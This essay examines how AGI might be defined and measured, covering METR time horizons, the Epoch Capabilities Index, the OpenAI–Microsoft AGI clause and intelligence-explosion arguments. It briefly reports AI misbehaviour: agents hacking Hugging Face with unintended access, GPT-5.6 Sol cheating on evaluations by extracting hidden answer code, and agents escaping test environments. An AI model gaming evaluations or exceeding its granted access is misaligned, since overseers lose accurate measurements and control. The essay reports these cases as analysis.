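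He proves that an agent can be AGI under one task distribution but not under another. The proof takes one task the agent does well and one it does badly, and compares a world that contains only the first with a world that contains only the second. This shows that the distribution can matter. But a world with a single task is a strange test of generality, and the proof does not show that an agent could count as AGI under one realistic mixture of work and not under another.

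Another theorem concerns smaller changes. Suppose an agent succeeds at every task in the current mixture but cannot transcribe music, which is not in it. If the breadth axiom allows failure on 5% of tasks, and music transcription grows to 6% of the mixture, the agent stops being AGI even though it hasn't changed. Majumdar claims in his abstract that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but his theorem requires a change larger than the allowed failure rate. A tiny change is enough only if the agent is already close to the limit.

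Majumdar also argues that no program could take any agent's code and always determine correctly whether the agent is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can answer a non-trivial question about behaviour correctly for every possible program. He assumes that tasks and agents have finite descriptions and that some agents are AGI and others are not.

Rice's theorem probably does not apply here, because it covers programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents have fixed budgets. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, a tester could run the agent on all of them. Even if the theorem does apply, it rules out only a method that is right about every possible agent. Engineers test flight software well enough for people to trust it, even though no algorithm can find every bug in every possible program.

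This matters for the speed of progress because Majumdar concludes that recursive self-improvement is ill-posed if an AI has to certify that it or its successor is AGI. But an AI that improves other AI systems can test whether a new version is better at tasks such as designing training runs, without certifying that it is AGI. Majumdar accepts that an agent may improve its performance on tasks it can observe, so his result does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

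His demand for a full specification does apply in practice. He calls AGI timelines a category error, which is a fair criticism of someone who gives a date without defining AGI, but not of the Metaculus questions, which list what a system must do. A concept can also be useful even if it depends on a task distribution. For example, fluency in Portuguese is a useful concept even though someone who speaks it fluently at work may be lost in a conversation about fishing nets.

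### Is AGI a milestone?

Narayanan and Kapoor think looking for the threshold is mostly a distraction. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an AI Snake Oil essay they wrote after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, they argue that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

AI as Normal Technology contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. A nuclear explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed the war and world politics almost immediately. AI as Normal Technology predicts that nobody will be able to observe AGI's arrival, because no particular level of ability has special significance, and that AGI's effects will depend on how quickly people adopt it. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and laws and norms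 had to adapt. Even the industrial revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year, and it mattered because that growth continued for decades. A later guide describes "a long causal chain" between better AI and its effects on society.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people could apply a definition of AGI based on effects only in retrospect. For example, whether an AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test of the model can settle the question. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning what its environment allows it to do, and argue that people can choose to withhold power from a system however capable it becomes.

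Some later events fit this account badly. Programmers adopted agents in late 2025 much faster than the history of electricity would suggest. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used access that nobody had meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had designed the agents' environment badly, and that programming has unusually few obstacles to adoption. But if programming is an exception, it is an important one, because much of AI research is programming and AI companies can use their own models as soon as they work. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not hold this research back much.

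A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, questions the comparison between AI and earlier technologies. When machines replaced muscle power, people could move to work that used their brains, but it is unclear where they would go if machines replaced brain power as well. AI might also be adopted faster than earlier technologies if it could itself do the reorganising and retraining that slowed them, though today's agents are still bad at such untidy work.

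Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong if AI became able to improve itself without limit, and recommend early warning systems to detect such self-improvement. They note that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger. So even if they are right that AGI is not a milestone, some other threshold could be.

A concept can be useful without a sharp line. Drivers turn on their headlights at dusk without knowing exactly when dusk begins.

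The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared reaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area in California. From a thousand miles away, the Bay Area is a single destination, and it is easy to tell whether a road leads towards it. A driver who gets close has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, and may not be able to say exactly when the journey ended. That uncertainty is a poor reason to doubt that the Bay Area exists or that the driver has nearly arrived.

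Toner similarly compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud that looks like a single point from a distance. She thinks AI is now inside the cloud, so "AGI" no longer indicates a direction, and people should name the specific change they mean. Her suggestions include fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion; AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause permanent job losses; and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. These milestones are also somewhat vague, but there is a reason to care whether AI has reached each one. That makes them more useful than AGI for planning, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case against AGI as a milestone applies to some of them more than others.

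### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A great deal of money once depended on whether AGI had arrived, under an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the agreement through OpenAI's public statements. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once OpenAI reached AGI.

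The charter's definition was too imprecise for this purpose. Even the $100 billion profit test, which the companies reportedly adopted in 2023, was open to dispute, because it referred to systems with the *ability* to generate that profit, and a system might have that ability years before it earned the money. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration.

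In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement that requires an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also made the panel's decision matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI.

| Date | What AGI would have changed | Who would have decided |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's commercial rights would have ended | OpenAI |
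| October 2025 | Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to confidential research methods | OpenAI, subject to the panel's approval |
| April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | Nobody |

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed, but two months later they amended the deal again. According to OpenAI (2026), it now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers from this that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no panel remains and that OpenAI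 has no duty to announce AGI.

The Decoder attributes the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, so new knowledge about AGI was not the reason the companies dropped the clause. But dropping it avoided an awkward dispute when Brockman announced "the AGI era" less than five months later. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have saved money by formally declaring AGI and persuading the expert panel to agree. The panel would have had to apply an unpublished definition, knowing that one side would lose heavily. Fixed dates and a cap on payments are much harder to dispute. Two companies with opposite interests need a far more precise definition of AGI than researchers need to discuss it.

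### Thresholds for particular dangerous abilities

AI developers also set thresholds in their safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards a model needs before the company uses or releases it. The frameworks mostly have separate thresholds for particular dangerous abilities instead of one for AGI. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, has levels for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has similar categories, and one of its tests for AI research is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

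A single AGI threshold would often trigger safeguards at the wrong time, because AI systems have uneven abilities and the risk depends more on a system's most dangerous ability than on its average. A model that could hack into banks but not manage a café would be far from AGI by most definitions, but its developer would still have to restrict it.

Different dangers also call for different safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about growing viruses will not stop an agent from escaping its test environment. And a particular ability is easier to test than general intelligence. Evaluators can ask some novices to use the model to plan a dangerous experiment and others to use only the internet, then measure how much the model helped.

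These thresholds are vague too, because help with a weapon comes in degrees. Developers can deal with this by acting before they are sure a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. This is sensible when an unnecessary safeguard does much less harm than a missing one.

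Thresholds for particular abilities could miss a danger that comes from high general ability. This concern led Altman and Brockman to propose limits on superintelligence in November 2026. They argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares human goals, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposed measure is perplexity, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Anews reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

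A perplexity limit would be precise and would avoid the need to weight ten different abilities, but it might not measure what matters. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity would also miss the effect of a better harness, so two agents built on the same model could differ greatly in ability but fall on the same side of the limit. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and that the proposal does not specify how to enforce the limits.

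## Has AI progress come in jumps or along a trend?

AI might have suddenly become much more capable at some point, even if nobody can say where AGI begins. To find out, researchers need a measure that works for both weak and strong models and covers several years. METR and the research institute Epoch AI have each built one. Both measures show fairly steady progress that sped up in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

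### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time skilled people need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. An agent then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks. METR fits a logistic curve that shows how success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and finds the task lengths at which the success rate on the curve is 50% and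 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. It doesn't mean that an agent could replace an employee for two hours, because METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would. An employee who knows the project might need much less time.

On the original set of tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 4 hours 50 minutes in November, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers. METR first estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Poleg, whose dashboard uses METR's data up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period, which is almost fourfold growth per year, and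 129 days since 2023, which is about sevenfold.

This is rapid growth, but not a jump. In 2025 METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date.

### Where the time horizon stops working

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the task set contains too few tasks of that length. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the data do not show where its success rate would fall to 50%.

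Cheating makes the problem worse. In June METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
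| By leaving them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The longest time in the table, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR concluded from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, so the 270-hour figure is not evidence of a discontinuity.

METR has since looked for harder tasks. Its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks, including a version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows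 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities still improve exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that require judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. The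 doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew with task length, for example because METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The horizons are also a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of agents. He estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments in the agents' favour, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap comes from the way METR times tasks, since an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals. The rest is probably because ordinary work is messier than benchmark tasks. Naam is right that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of job an agent can take over,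 but his estimates don't show that the benchmark trend is wrong.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models score almost nothing on it and later ones almost full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks with a method from educational testing, where students who sat different exams still need comparable marks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

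expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the table of scores, then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The calculation uses no release dates or information about computing power, so a steady trend in the results does not come from assuming steady progress.

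WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Because the slopes differ, the same improvement would look much more sudden to someone who followed only ARC-AGI than to someone who followed only WeirdML.

These are some of the models that set a record on the index when they came out:

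| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

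The most abrupt change came in the second half of 2024, when the record rose by 12.7 points in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. According to Epoch AI, the earlier rate was about 8 points a year, so this was about 19 months of progress in six. Together, o1-mini and o1 put AI about a year ahead of the earlier trend. That is noticeable but small compared with the jumps of ten years or more that people usually mean by a discontinuity. No record after o1 beat the previous one by much more than 3 points.

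### What changed in 2024

Progress also sped up, and this has mattered more than the jump. Epoch AI finds that progress on its index became about 90% faster in April 2024, and that progress in METR's series became 40% faster that October. It also finds that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

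Epoch AI's justification for using a single index is that models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. But the index's points have no meaning apart from the benchmarks. A ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on ARC-AGI by about eight, whether the model started at 130 or 150, but nobody knows whether the two gains represent equal increases in intelligence.

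Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. Two straight lines best described the ECI, METR's horizons (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep as the other. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so the data are not yet enough to distinguish a single change of pace from continuing acceleration.

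A fourth index, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a real change might not be detectable. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

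The same caution applies to the agreement between METR's and Epoch AI's results. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 130 days, which is almost exactly the rate in METR's data. Because the rule comes from models that both organisations had tested, the match is mainly evidence that the two measures respond to the same improvements.

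Progress at Anthropic may have accelerated again. METR spent almost three months examining the company's internal data and reported in November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's own index. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

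The record across all companies did not speed up in the same way, at least until summer 2026. It rose at just under 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, as Naam points out, and its unreleased models are not on Epoch AI's index.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

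The average across many abilities can rise smoothly even when particular abilities improve in jumps. If a hundred abilities each appeared overnight, at times spread evenly over three years, the average would rise steadily.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such jumps were common. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, and accuracy rose sharply once the model had 13 billion weights. The paper worried many people interested in AI safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

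A year later, in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a model is working out a sum with a five-digit answer and has the same probability of getting each digit right. If that probability rises steadily from 50% to 65%, 80% and 95%, the share of completely correct answers goes from 3% to 12%, 33% and 77%. A researcher who gives credit only for complete answers will see almost no progress and then a sudden rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported cases of emergence had used one of two all-or-nothing scores. The three researchers also made ordinary image-recognition models appear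 to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable score.

Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The strict score is also often the one that matters, because a single wrong digit makes an invoice wrong. So a model can improve gradually and still become useful for a task suddenly.

Later work still found some jumps. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. On some tests, including a broad exam of school and university subjects, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. That same year, Schaeffer and other colleagues found another reason test scores can surprise forecasters. A multiple-choice score depends on how much probability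 a model gives to the specific wrong answers listed, which is much harder to predict than the model's general improvement. Forecasters can therefore predict the average across many tests fairly well and still be wrong about when a model will acquire a given skill.

### How steady gains can feel like a threshold

The arithmetic of the five-digit sum also applies to agents, as it did to the long computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. If a task has 100 independent steps and all must go right, an agent succeeds 37% of the time at 99% reliability per step, 61% at 99.5% and 90% at 99.9%. Someone who delegated the whole task would find the 99% agent nearly useless and the 99.9% agent dependable.

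Many programmers describe the end of 2025 this way. *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026) dates the change to November, when GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Willison says both were only "incrementally better" than earlier models. Before them, an agent's code mostly worked, but he had to watch the agent closely. Afterwards, the agent did what he asked almost every time, so he could ask for a whole Mac application and expect it to work.

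Although thousands of programmers noticed a change, the measurements are consistent with Willison's view that the models themselves improved only a little. On the ECI, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0, no better than GPT-5 in August. On METR's measure, which is closer to programming, Opus 4.5 had a horizon 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's. That is only slightly more than the 1.8-fold increase expected from METR's trend since 2023 over the three and a half months between the two releases.

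The threshold may come as much from the user's decision as from the agent's reliability. A programmer might save an hour whenever an agent succeeds and lose three hours finding and repairing the damage whenever it fails. She would break even at a success rate of 75%, so an improvement from 70% to 80% would take her from doing all the work herself to delegating all of it. Other programmers will save and lose different amounts of time and so switch at different times, but if these amounts are similar across a profession, many of its members will switch within a few months of one another.

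### Is the risk the same at every step?

The 100-step calculation assumes a constant risk of failure, which can be tested with METR's data. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents might have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it completed half of one-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

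On this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* has a success rate of 0.5^(*t*/*h*) on a task of length *t*. The rate is 80% when *t*/*h* is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, so every agent's 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. This ratio was roughly right when Ord proposed the model. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about four. The model was also consistent with METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which suggested that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

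A constant hazard fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. On the same original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of almost eleven. An agent with a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon would complete 27-minute tasks 94% of the time, rather than 80%. Opus 4.5's success rate therefore fell less between those two task lengths than a constant hazard would predict.

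Differences between tasks are the most likely explanation. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon, it would succeed in all six of METR's attempts on only 1.6% of those tasks and fail in all six on another 1.6%. METR's rule of thumb is that each share is about a third.

Such differences make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose half the tasks at every length are familiar to an agent, with a 10% risk of failure per hour, and the other half are unfamiliar, with a 90% risk. The agent completes half of one-hour tasks. With a constant hazard of 50% per hour, it would complete only 0.4% of eight-hour tasks, but with this mix it completes about 22%, nearly all of them familiar. The same pattern would appear if agents noticed and repaired some of their mistakes, so that an early mistake in a long task didn't always cause failure.

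Agents' success rates also fall slowly as tasks get longer in real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents in October 2026 completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling the length squared the success rate, the second figure would be about 21%. Success rates varied by kind of work too, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing one kind of code.

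Ord's proposal is still a useful first approximation, especially for tasks whose steps are similar. But if the main problem is that some tasks are beyond an agent, a small gain in reliability will not suddenly enable agents to do every long task. Instead, each new model will add to the kinds of task that agents nearly always complete. Users may feel that a threshold has been crossed when these include the tasks they do most often. On this account, programmers would feel this in one year and accountants in another, because agents would not become dependable for everyone at once.

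### Would AGI show up in economic growth?

Karpathy expects that nobody will feel such a moment in the economy as a whole. According to 吴 (2026), *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("How will we know that AGI has really arrived?"), he thinks AGI will blend smoothly into existing growth and people will not be able to find the turning point even in hindsight. Karpathy made the argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025. He had looked for the effects of computers and the smartphone in gross domestic product (GDP) figures and could not find them, because each technology spread slowly and began with few of the uses it later had. He regards AI as more of the same automation and expects growth to continue at about 2% a year.

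Patel gave the strongest reply in the same conversation, arguing that AGI would itself be a worker, whereas computers and smartphones made human workers more productive. The supply of human workers grows slowly because each takes about twenty years to raise and educate, but companies could add AI workers as fast as they could build chips and power stations. When places such as Shenzhen combined a large supply of workers with investment, their economies grew by around 10% a year for decades. Growth has also sped up before. For most of history, the world economy grew by a small fraction of a percent a year, until the industrial revolution raised growth to the 2% that Karpathy treats as normal.

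Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much work AI can do. Suppose every product needs equal amounts of two kinds of labour, and AI takes over one kind at almost no cost. If all the people who did that work move to the other kind, output doubles and then stops rising, because human labour is still scarce. A doubling spread over fifty years adds only 1.4 percentage points a year to growth, which might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good period. Over ten years it adds about 7 points, which would be obvious. If AI could do both kinds of work, including the physical part, the limit would disappear and Patel's comparison with Shenzhen would apply to the whole world.

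Karpathy's evidence comes from technologies that left most work to people, so it supports his forecast for agents that remain good at programming and poor at running a café. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. His forecast is also about GDP, which can stay on its old path for years after the technology changes. For example, the ECI's trend changed in 2024 without a matching change in economic growth.

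## Why might AI improve AI quickly, and what could slow it?

AI has improved along smooth trends in recent years, while people did most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, those trends may no longer be a good guide to future progress. Progress could speed up, or it could slow down even with AI doing all the research, because each advance may make the next one harder to find.

### Good's argument and its hidden premises

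Most accounts of an intelligence explosion go back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected that machine by 2000 and claimed that human survival depended on building it early.

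In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identifies an unstated premise of this argument, that people will create human-level AI by a method they can extend to produce greater intelligence. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce a genius. Copying a human brain into a computer has a similar limit, since a more exact copy would not be more intelligent. Machine learning looks easier to extend, and language models have supported Chalmers on this point so far, because developers have kept improving them with more computing power and better training. The argument also assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way.

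The argument that AI could rapidly improve AI depends most heavily on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems aren't necessarily better designers. Returns could also diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. AI could keep improving itself this way forever without becoming more than about 21% more intelligent than it was at the start.

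Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, if better programmers can build systems that program better still. Other abilities would improve rapidly only if they were correlated with programming. This version fits systems with uneven abilities better than Good's does, although Chalmers thought it unclear whether any system below the human level overall could start the process.

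In 1996 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument about speed. He imagined human-level AI designing its own computers, with computing speed doubling after every two years of the designers' work. Once the designers themselves run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But this treats building a computer as if it were all thinking. Chip factories don't get built faster just because their designers think faster. Likewise, anything Good's machine designed would still have to be built.

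### A missing piece, or weaker systems first?

Good's argument leaves open how sudden the change would be, and Yudkowsky and another AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, have long disagreed about it. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means average growth of about 19% a year, compared with a normal rate of about 3%.

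Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse AI will probably exist before an incredibly intelligent one, and that it will already transform the economy almost as much. He expects people to use weaker systems to speed up science, industry and AI research, so the strongest systems will arrive in a world already changing fast. He therefore thinks a "slow" takeoff means AI has large effects *sooner*.

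Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online. Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful system will have precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have at least 10% of the impact. He argued that AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology yet broke the previous trend in Go performance, and that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He expected world output to stay on its usual path until a sufficiently general AI appeared, improved itself and abruptly killed everyone.

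Christiano and Yudkowsky interpret the chimpanzee example differently. Christiano thinks chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution never selected them for usefulness. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he expects the usefulness of AI to rise smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that evolution selected humans for tasks like chipping hand axes, not for building nuclear power plants, yet a fairly small number of genetic changes gave them brains that also worked for nuclear physics. He concludes that a small change in design can hugely increase generality, and that AI developers could come across such a change.

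Evolution shows that such a leap is possible, but it is weaker evidence that AI will take this route. A company can sell an AI that is only half as good as a human programmer, and it will then spend the money on the next version. Apes got no comparable benefit from a partial ability to do physics. Yudkowsky has a better point about obstacles outside the technology. He notes that when scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, designing one in an hour helps little, because testing and approval take up nearly all the time.

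Neither forecast about world output has been properly tested yet. Output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. Yudkowsky expected this of the period before AGI, but Christiano did not say that the doubling should have started by now. Growth could also be abrupt and still meet Christiano's test, since three years at 3% followed by one at 83% would double output in four years.

Measured abilities have so far improved more as Christiano expected. Even the reasoning models of 2024 did not bring many years of progress at once. Weaker systems have also become useful in AI research before anything widely accepted as AGI has been built. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, the precursor of a self-improving AI was only "tentatively helping to build smaller AIs", whereas today's agents already do much of the programming at AI companies.

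Yudkowsky can reply that today's models still lack the deeper generality he had in mind. In 2021 he called GPT-3's generality "weirdly shallow". If that also applies to Astra, gradual progress in language models is weak evidence about what will happen when somebody discovers what they lack. This reply is consistent, but it makes his view hard to test before the leap occurs. And each year that AI gradually takes on more of the work in the economy and in laboratories, it becomes a little less likely that the decisive step will come from a system with no powerful predecessors.

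### When does the loop speed up?

A simple model shows what must be true for Good's argument to hold. Let *A* be software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power for the same result. Let *R* be all the research effort people and machines have ever put into improving the software. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times *A* doubles each time *R* doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips.

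1. By the definition of *r*, *A* is proportional to *Rʳ*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is therefore *r* times that of *R*.
2. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research done each month is therefore proportional to *A*, and *R* grows at a rate proportional to *A*/*R*.
3. Since *R* is proportional to *A*^(1/*r*), the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*/*A*^(1/*r*), which equals *A*^(1 − 1/*r*).

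Better software supplies more researchers, but raising *R* by another 1% takes more new research as *R* grows. If *r* is above 1, the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) |
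|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 27 years |

At *r* = 0.7, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Automation might still bring an initial burst of progress if the AI researchers could do much more work than the humans they replaced. At *r* = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula reaches infinity in less than 21 months. No real system could reach infinity, so at least one of the assumptions must fail at some point.

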